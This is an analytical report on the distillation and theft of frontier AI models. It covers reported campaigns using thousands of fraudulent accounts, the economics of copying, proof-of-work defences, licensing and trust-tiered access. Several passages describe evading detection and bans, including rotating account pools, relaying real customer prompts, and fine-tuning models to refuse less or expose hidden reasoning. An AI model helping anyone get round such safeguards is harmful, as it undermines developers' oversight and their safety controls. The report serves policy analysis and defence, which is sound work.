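# Tiered access, fine-tuning services and licensed weights as responses to AI model theft

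## What can be copied from an AI model, and how?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn money by letting other people use their AI models. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful replies. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer, so most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on computers they control. They sell access through an API, a paid interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Some also adapt a model to a customer's data, sell permission to train other models on its output, or supply the weights under contract. Each of these arrangements gives the customer something that could help them build a copy.

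### Theft and distillation

Weight theft means obtaining the same model by taking its weight files, whether by intrusion, through an insider, or through a leak from a company that holds a licensed copy. Distillation produces a different model that behaves similarly. A developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, collects its responses, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate them.

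Most distillation is routine. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives several examples, including Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, and OpenAI, which offers business customers tools for distilling custom versions of its models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, defines distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Read literally, that definition leaves out cases where a developer sells a customer permission to distil its models, as OpenAI in effect does.

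The two bodies also define adversarial distillation differently. The Frontier Model Forum says it often involves covert or indirect access by someone who sees only the teacher's outputs, and often breaches the developer's terms. CNAS restricts the term to unauthorised, large-scale extraction from US systems for the benefit of a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction, which excludes an American start-up that copies an American rival through fake accounts. CNAS drafted its definition with sanctions in mind, and a narrow definition suits that purpose, but a developer loses much the same thing whoever does the copying. It is therefore more useful here to define the term more widely, as distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner, usually at scale and through disguised accounts, whether or not it breaks the law. The "distillation attacks" in Anthropic's *Strengthening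 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) are campaigns of this kind.

### What each arrangement exposes

Even if a developer sells only its model's final answers, a copier can pair each answer with its prompt and train a student model to imitate the pairs, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The developer's model, known as the teacher, can also clean the copier's existing training data by picking out errors and duplicates. In reinforcement learning, where a student is rewarded for good attempts at a problem, the teacher can judge which attempts are good. CNAS points out that checking a sum takes no great ability, but checking that a whole codebase still works after translation into another programming language takes a very capable model, so even a short verdict can be worth buying. The copier still has to supply a base model and the computing power to train it, and the Frontier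 Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards its answer, can also be copied. They show a student model the steps to an answer, which it would otherwise have to work out itself. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which a student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The student trained on full traces therefore failed about 30% fewer problems. Anthropic was testing its own product, and because the test compares full traces with summaries, it does not measure the total gain from distillation. The result still suggests why many developers hide the traces and why copiers try to recover them.

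Token probabilities lie beneath the text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The customer normally sees only the token that the model picked. Suppose that the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 at some point in a sentence, "Sydney" 0.06, and everything else the remaining 0.04. The visible text yields one word. The full list also shows how plausible the teacher finds each alternative, and a student can learn from all of it at once by minimising

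L = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

where p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With text alone, the sum shrinks to a single term for the token that appeared. A copier could estimate the missing figures by asking the same question repeatedly, but slowly: pinning down a probability of 0.01 to within about a tenth of its value takes some 9,900 samples, for one position in one sentence. The Frontier Model Forum lists access to probabilities and to a model's inner activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, among the techniques of authorised distillation. Adversarial distillers often have to manage with outputs.

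A fine-tuning interface exposes a model in a different way. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that version. The weights stay with the provider, but a copier gains some influence over how the model behaves, and could in principle train it to write out reasoning it would otherwise withhold, or to refuse less. Any training loss the service reports also reveals information about the model, because the loss is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the customer's examples.

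Someone who holds the weights can obtain everything above. They can generate unlimited answers and traces, read every probability and activation, and fine-tune the model as they like, paying only for the computers. They also get any refusals that the developer trained into the model, but can train them away, and they avoid any separate filters that run on the developer's servers. US companies have spent heavily on guarding weights against hackers and insiders. CNAS observes that distillation bypasses those defences because it needs no access to the weights.

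### The reported campaigns

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three generated over 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, reaching Claude through resale networks that supply such accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a larger figure for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

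| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the laboratory sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (reported February 2026) | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading against set criteria; politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI (reported February 2026) | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer-use agents; computer vision |
| MiniMax (reported February 2026) | over 13 million | agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |
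| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | over 151 million | reasoning traces, especially for agentic tasks, software engineering, kernel development and long tasks |

In "agentic" work, a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It appears repeatedly in the table because it is among the things developers can charge most for, and because the public internet has few worked examples of it.

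MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the February total. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller, but some of its exchanges were for grading, and a grading exchange can be worth more than its length suggests.

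Counts of exchanges are hard to interpret without knowing how long the exchanges were. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion tokens for the whole supervised fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". But a third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is roughly 8 to 21 times R1's set. The three laboratories also took unequal shares. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set, while MiniMax's would come to well over 100 billion. The detected traffic could therefore have supplied a great deal of MiniMax's training data, but for DeepSeek it looks more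 like a supplement, unless much went undetected or came from other companies' models.

Alibaba's campaign was much larger. Anthropic first described it in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story. In the letter, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later figure of 151 million covers an overlapping period, so the two cannot be added together. At its peak, the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the traces to train three versions of its Qwen models, and that when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

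Anthropic reports that over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This let Moonshot collect outputs without inventing the prompts. In February, Anthropic had described repetitive prompts, sent in tens of thousands of variations, as a hallmark of distillation, but requests relayed from real customers need not follow that pattern.

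The US government made its own attributions in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, MiniMax improved its M2 model with reasoning and software engineering drawn from Claude and Gemini, and StepFun sought coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model.

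The agencies go further and conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. That does not quite follow, because a company can distill on a large scale and still do most of the development work itself.

### How far outsiders can check the claims

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the accusation, and Alibaba gave Reuters no immediate comment in June. The fullest exchange began when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to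 *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Xia's count starts late. AsiaOne reported that Fable 5 first launched on 9 June and that Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. The earlier launch adds only a few days of access, so Xia's point is some evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 on Fable from the start. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in a last round of training on a nearly finished model.

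Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the K3 claim, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. On 27 July, before the agencies' advisory, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responded that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The second statement, even if true, does not rebut the accusation.

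The best-supported claim is that Chinese laboratories sent Claude very large numbers of requests. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from other companies, and says that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. However, the logs are Anthropic's own, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses and argues in the same post for US export controls on chips. The advisory also supports this claim, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records, and some of its dates seem inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions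 of R1 and V3.

How much the copying helped is far less certain. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the base model nor either set of data, and would need hundreds of millions of dollars for the computing. Benchmark scores cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in software and science and lag on abstract puzzles, but this would be expected whether their developers had distilled the useful skills or simply concentrated on them. CNAS instead infers that distillation helped, because firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly go to this trouble for nothing. That seems reasonable, but it does not establish the size of the effect. Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns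 collected. This is evidence that such data can help, but it does not establish what any particular laboratory did with the data it collected.

### Four questions about control

A developer that sells access to a model wants to protect its lead over competitors and keep some control over what people do with the model's abilities. Four questions help show how much of that control the developer keeps under a given arrangement.

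1. Can the developer see how the model is used? Through its own API it sees the prompts, the accounts and the network addresses. It may see little or nothing when a customer reaches the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their inputs with model providers.

2. Can it change the safeguards? While the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can retrain it or tighten a filter at any time, and every customer gets the new version. It has no such hold over a student, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models that others distil from it.

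3. Can it stop the use? Revocation, the power to cut off a customer after granting access, is simple for a single account. Alibaba's second pool of accounts shows how little that may achieve against a determined copier.

4. What is left in others' hands if the arrangement fails? It may be a store of saved answers, a finished student model, or the weights themselves. The loss can also spread beyond the first copier, since other Chinese developers, CNAS warns, can freely distil from a model that has already absorbed the teacher's abilities.

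## When does copying pay, and what does it cost the developer?

How hard a developer should work to keep control of a model depends partly on what a copier stands to gain. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this question for online services that trained small predictive models for customers and charged for each prediction. They observed that copying undermines such a business when a customer can train and extract a model for less than they would otherwise pay for predictions.

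In 2016, simple models on online prediction services were easy to copy. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d input numbers into a probability, has d + 1 unknown values. The services returned the probability very precisely, so each reply gave the copier one equation, and d + 1 replies were usually enough to solve for every value. Tramèr and colleagues needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy four models they had set up themselves on Amazon and BigML. BigML's minimum charge was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the longest of these attacks would have cost between 40 cents and $20. Without the probabilities, copying some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

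Distilling a large language model takes far more queries, plus a training run and, where the developer forbids copying, some effort to avoid detection. The comparison is the same as in 2016, but the copier has more costs.

### The copying condition

Copying pays when

m × p × N + T + E + L < A

- N is the number of tokens of the teacher's output that the copier needs for training.
- p is the price of one token.
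- m is the number of tokens the copier has to buy for each one it can use. It equals 1 if nothing goes to waste, and a defence that spoils nine answers in ten raises it to 10.
- T is the cost of training the student, including experiments that fail.
- E is the cost of evasion, such as fake accounts, resellers' fees and replacements for banned accounts.
- L is the expected legal cost: the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.
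- A is the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same benefit.

The meaning of A depends on the copier. A company that only wants to use the model could keep paying for it. If it copies the model instead, it saves the price p on every token but pays k per token to run its own student, so over Q tokens it saves (p − k) × Q. Suppose the whole copying project costs $2 million, the teacher's tokens cost $20 per million and the student's cost $5 per million to produce. The project breaks even after about 133 billion tokens. A small customer will never use that many, but a popular coding product might.

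A company that wants to sell its own model cannot simply buy access instead of copying, because the developers' terms forbid using model outputs to build competing models. For this company, A is the cost of gaining the same abilities independently. That is much less than the cost of a whole frontier model, since the company needs a base model and a good deal of its own training whether or not it copies. A mostly covers the data and experiments that the teacher's outputs would replace.

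Distillation can replace human labour. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western laboratories pay data companies billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. It says that Zyphra, like the Chinese laboratories, prefers to distil because this is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality. Distillation can also replace computing power. A Chinese laboratory may have money but be unable to buy enough chips, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, describes API access as one of the few other ways to get more computing power. Such a laboratory might pay more for a teacher's tokens than it would cost to generate them on its own machines if it had enough of them.

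### A worked example

The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February totaled about 16 million exchanges. Assuming each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, the campaigns produced 32 billion tokens. These would cost $480,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million.

More capable models cost more. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50 for that model. The same 32 billion tokens would cost $640,000, $1.28 million or $1.6 million, respectively. The bill also depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange, and Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens would raise the total to as many as 400 billion tokens. The table shows the bill at list prices and if a defence makes each usable token 10 or 100 times more expensive.

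| Teacher and assumed output | No defence (m = 1) | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, 32 billion tokens | $640,000 | $6.4 million | $64 million |
| Fable 5.2, 32 billion tokens | $1.28 million | $12.8 million | $128 million |
| Fable 5.2, 400 billion tokens | $16 million | $160 million | $1.6 billion |

These figures exclude the cost of prompts. If each exchange used 10,000 input tokens, at Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million, prompts would add $640,000 and double the smallest bill. Long agentic tasks can easily reach that length because the model processes earlier steps again at each new step, though Anthropic charges much less for text it has stored from a previous request.

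Batch discounts and flat-fee subscriptions can also lower a copier's bill. Anthropic halves the price for customers who send requests in batches and can wait for the answers. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI bill API customers by the token from prepaid balances, but that Claude's consumer plans charge a flat fee for a usage quota. A copier that exhausts the quota on thousands of such accounts could pay well below the list price. Interconnects notes that Anthropic did not say whether the February traffic came through the API, the chat application or its coding tool.

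The training run itself adds little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 32 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4,300 hours, or about $13,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Most of T goes toward finding out which data to use and how to use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

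Buying training examples from a model can cost far less than paying experts to write them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. A similar set would cost $80,000 at Opus 5.5's price, or $40 million if human experts wrote the examples for an assumed $50 each. Even a defence that made the tokens 100 times more expensive would raise the copier's bill only to $8 million.

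### Raising the copier's costs

Well before the current campaigns, researchers looked for ways to make copiers do more work than other customers. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed making users solve a puzzle before they see each answer. The server issues a string of characters, and the user's computer has to add an ending that makes the string's hash, a scrambled fixed-length number, begin with a given number of zeros. The computer can find such an ending only by trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average for k zeros in binary, so seven more zeros mean 128 times as much work. The server can check the result with a single calculation.

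The puzzles get harder as a user draws out more information. To estimate how much each query reveals, the developer trains a group of models on its own data and compares their answers. An answer reveals little about the training data when the models agree and more when they disagree. The server adds up these estimates for each user and uses the total to set the difficulty.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method against eight attacks on four datasets. Attackers' scores grew up to seven times faster than ordinary users'. The puzzles multiplied the computation attackers needed by as much as 100 but less than doubled it for ordinary users, and the answers stayed equally accurate.

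The method would be hard to apply to today's campaigns. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and assumed that ordinary users send random examples of the kind of image the model was trained on. Requests to a language model follow no such common pattern, and those that Moonshot relayed to Claude came from real users. The server also has to know who each user is. A copier with 25,000 accounts can spread its queries so thinly that every account keeps a low score and an easy puzzle. A hundredfold increase in computing work is also not the same as m = 100 in the table, because the puzzles add a separate cost, which might be small next to the price of the tokens.

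Legal penalties could add more to the expected cost of copying than higher token prices do, even if the chance of a penalty is small. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argue that the Chinese companies went ahead with copying because the expected cost was "trivial relative to the value extracted". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the expected cost near zero and proposes export restrictions, followed if necessary by sanctions that would block the companies' dealings with the United States. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion in business adds $10 million to L, more than a tenfold rise in token prices adds to the smallest bill in the table. The threat has to be credible, though, and Just Security acknowledges that Chinese firms under export restrictions have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within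 weeks.

American companies have faced little risk either. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that developers have largely left their bans on building competing models unenforced, and that they restricted accounts in one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

### How good is the copy?

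A is the most uncertain term in the condition because it depends on how much work distillation saves. Anthropic says competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Epoch AI's estimate, which it describes as weakly supported, is more modest. It suggests that distillation may let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so by this estimate distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

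The difference affects how strong a defence needs to be. Suppose a laboratory faces a $100 million computing bill. If distillation cuts the bill to a third, it saves $67 million, and the developer would have to raise the price of Opus 5.5's tokens about 100-fold to remove most of the gain. If distillation saves only 5%, a tenfold increase is enough.

Lambert's estimates are nearer the lower end. In February he wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the other two laboratories had probably collected enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of their training. He compared their total with the 20 billion tokens of examples used for Olmo 3, an open model from his own institute, and thought that ten times as much would be very reasonable. He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese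 laboratories can do at that stage. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher model makes a student model worse, and fitting the data into a training process is a research problem.

His main reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so the copier must pay for the computing that produces them, which is most of the cost. A teacher can help the student get started. An untrained student that solves one problem in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from, but only about ten if distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten. After that, the student improves through its own practice.

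*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* makes a similar argument and adds that developers can do without even the head start. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. The author expects that a laboratory cut off from American models could do the same, or hire experts in China.

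In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert reaches the same broad conclusion about more recent models. He thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs some good solutions to learn from. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open models have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. He believes Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3, although the US agencies say Moonshot used its data.

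The sceptics, like Anthropic, have a stake in this dispute, since Lambert has built open models partly by distillation and Zyphra distils too. Their account of training is the more detailed one, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that distillation transfers all of a model's abilities. However, it still allows for large savings on particular skills. If agentic coding is one of them, a copier could gain little overall and still take a profitable part of the developer's business.

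Some observers think copying holds China back. *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026) reports a warning from Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, that relying on it could harm China. The investor Kevin Xu has suggested that laboratories dependent on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he expects losing access to be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories without the data that companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi collect from their own products. If he is right, preventing distillation would give American developers a short-term advantage but might strengthen their rivals later.

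The student models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 suggest that selling tokens gives away less than selling the weights, contrary to a more extreme view in online discussion that it amounts to selling the weights about four months later. According to Epoch AI, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. The student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Someone with R1's weights would have had its full performance at once. DeepSeek also had full access to the model it was distilling, which an outside copier lacks.

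The comparison is more accurate when made in terms of time. A developer can charge a premium only while its model is clearly better than cheaper ones. Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If distillation cut that lag to four months, the developer would lose three of the seven months in which it could charge a premium, even if no copier matched its model exactly.

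### What the developer loses

The copier's savings and the developer's losses can be very different amounts. A developer loses profit on customers who leave for the student and may also have to cut prices for those who stay. Suppose it takes in $1 billion a year from a model that costs $500 million a year to run, and a cheaper student takes 10% of the usage and forces a 20% price cut on the rest. Revenue falls to $720 million and running costs to $450 million, so profit drops from $500 million to $270 million. The departing customers account for $50 million of the loss and the price cut for $180 million. The copier's own purchases offset perhaps a few million dollars of this.

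Copying causes only part of such a loss. The rival might have built a model without distillation, though later or slightly worse, and American developers also compete with one another. Anthropic cut the price of its top general model within months, from $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cut could reflect pressure from rivals, lower running costs or both, and list prices alone don't show which.

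### When can the two sides agree on a licence?

If copying will happen anyway, the developer may do better to sell permission. Let K be what the buyer would spend to get the outputs covertly. This is everything on the left of the copying condition except T, which the buyer spends on training the student either way. Let V be the extra value of a licensed student over a covert one. The licensed student may be better, because the developer can supply reasoning traces and token probabilities. It is also lawful, so the buyer can sell it to customers who would avoid a suspect model. The most the buyer will pay for a license is K + V.

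On the other side, let H₁ be the profit that the developer would lose to a licensed student, and H₂ the profit that it would lose to a covert copy. It needs at least the difference, because H₂ is gone whether it sells or not. A fee F is acceptable to both when

H₁ − H₂ ≤ F ≤ K + V

Suppose covert access costs the buyer $5 million and a licensed student would be worth $15 million more than a covert one. The buyer will pay up to $20 million for a license. If the licensed student would cost the developer $40 million in profit and the covert copy $30 million, the developer needs a fee of at least $10 million. The two can settle on any fee between $10 million and $20 million.

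A strong defence raises both the most the buyer will pay and the least the developer will accept. Suppose the covert student would be worth $30 million to the buyer after training costs, and the developer raises the cost of covert access from $5 million to $50 million. The buyer gives up on copying. Without a licence it gets nothing, so it will pay up to the full value of a licensed student, $45 million. The developer no longer expects to lose anything to a copy, so it needs the full $40 million. A deal is still possible, but at a much higher fee and within a narrower range.

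If the licensed student had threatened $50 million of the developer's profit, the defence would have ruled out a deal. Once copying is under control, licensing makes sense only where the student is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. That favours buyers in other lines of business over direct competitors. The developer also has to count its losses if others distil the licensed student, which could raise H₁ considerably.

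Law-abiding buyers may have the most reason to pay. A large American company has more to lose in court than a Chinese laboratory, so its L is higher and covert copying is a poor alternative to paying. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a gap in the market: Western laboratories may lawfully train on the outputs of Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs.

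### What the economic models leave out

Economists have studied how openly a developer should release a model, which is closely related to how much it should restrict access. Three recent economic models of this choice are useful here, but none includes a rival that trains on the outputs the developer sells.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer whose customer adapts its model into a product over two periods, with a competing developer arriving in the second. Openness, meaning published information and tools, makes the model easier to adapt now but also makes it easier for the customer to switch later. The customer also gains experience that is useful only with the original model. If this experience is worth little, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the customer leave. If it is worth more, the developer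 keeps the fee high and restricts openness to retain the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts the fee to encourage use and can be more open again. A law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that expects to lose the customer anyway goes back to charging a high fee.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, treats an open release as giving up immediate revenue from selling access in exchange for outside help with improving the model. Companies with a moderate share of the possible applications gain most from openness, because small ones need the revenue and dominant ones have little use for the help. In Habibi's data, a ten-point lead in quality over the best open model is associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance of an open release.

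Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, look at a general developer and a specialist that improves its model for one field, under a regulator that penalises closed models. The general developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − R

where ω is openness on a scale from 0 to 1, and α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, the cost of running the model is c, and R is a penalty that applies only if ω falls below the regulator's threshold. Without regulation, a developer with a strong model generally prefers to keep it closed, because the model earns enough without the specialist's improvements.

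In the model by Xu and colleagues, the competitor benefits from what the developer publishes, whether or not it sees the answers the developer sells. Habibi weighs revenue from API sales against the loss of outside help, but doesn't count the risk that API customers build a rival. The payoff in Qiu and colleagues has no term for that risk either. This omission probably makes closed release look safer than it is, especially for developers with a large lead. In the last two models, a large lead is the main reason to stay closed, but it also makes the developer's AI worth copying. One could include copying by subtracting an expected loss that grows with the number of answers sold and the developer's lead over free alternatives.

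### How cheap open-weight rivals limit the gains

Restricting a model protects only its advantage over the best alternative. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (July 2026) reports that Chinese companies released three models in two months that came close to the American frontier at far lower prices. It suggests that frontier AI could become a low-margin business. A developer cannot reverse this trend by hiding its reasoning traces or checking its customers more carefully. The weights of many Chinese models are already public, and new restrictions can only affect what their makers learn from now on.

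Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on these models too. Some also use them to train their own models. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that pre-trained its Inkling model independently and then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. If Moonshot's models gained some of their abilities from Claude, an American competitor may have acquired some of those abilities without paying Anthropic or breaking its terms.

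A free teacher also reduces what a developer can charge for a licence. In the earlier example, a buyer facing the strong defence would pay up to $45 million. If the buyer can instead train a student worth $25 million on a free open-weight model, it will pay no more than $20 million. The developer would still lose $40 million to a licensed student, so it will sell only if it would otherwise lose at least $20 million to the student trained on the free model.

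How long this limit lasts depends partly on how good the copies are. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distilling American models, better defences should gradually widen the gap between closed and open models, and restricting access will protect developers more. If Lambert is right that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, open models will keep improving without it, and a developer that restricts access will lose some sales for a fairly small gain in protection.

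## Can developers sort customers by how far they trust them?

Customers who pay more for an AI model usually get larger quotas or a more capable version. These price tiers do little to prevent copying, because the tokens for a large copying campaign may cost only a few million dollars. A trust tier depends on who the customer is, what they want to do, and how much of that the developer has checked. OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access. The two kinds of tier can still overlap, as OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan before they can join.

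Developers built most trust tiers to prevent misuse, especially hacking, so any protection against copying is largely a side effect. The abilities that need the most supervision are not always the ones a competitor wants. A lab trying to improve its own coding model can learn a great deal from ordinary programming answers, which developers sell to almost anyone.

### How a trust tier works

OpenAI's programme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak, follows the usual steps. An individual first secures the account with at least two sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key. They then prove their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this involves a government ID, customer checks like those banks carry out, and signals such as the health of the device. A company called Persona runs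 the process. Passing every check doesn't guarantee approval.

Applicants may also have to state a purpose. OpenAI can ask an organisation about its security work, the tasks it wants help with and the workspace it will use. Approved customers must accept a policy against cyber abuse and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

In return, trusted customers get wider permissions. OpenAI uses separate programs called classifiers to screen for dangerous requests, and it also trains the model itself to refuse some of them. The company can switch off the classifiers for one customer and leave them on for another without changing the model. Changing what the model itself refuses usually takes a differently trained version.

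The developer keeps monitoring customers after approving them and can withdraw the access it granted. Individual members who fail to add a hardware key keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to standard access. A developer can also place users below the standard level of trust. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers

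The programme started as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. Filters that check only the wording will either block honest work or let attacks through. Knowing who is asking gives the developer more evidence of what the request is for.

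In April OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It later gave the model to American and British government institutes for testing.

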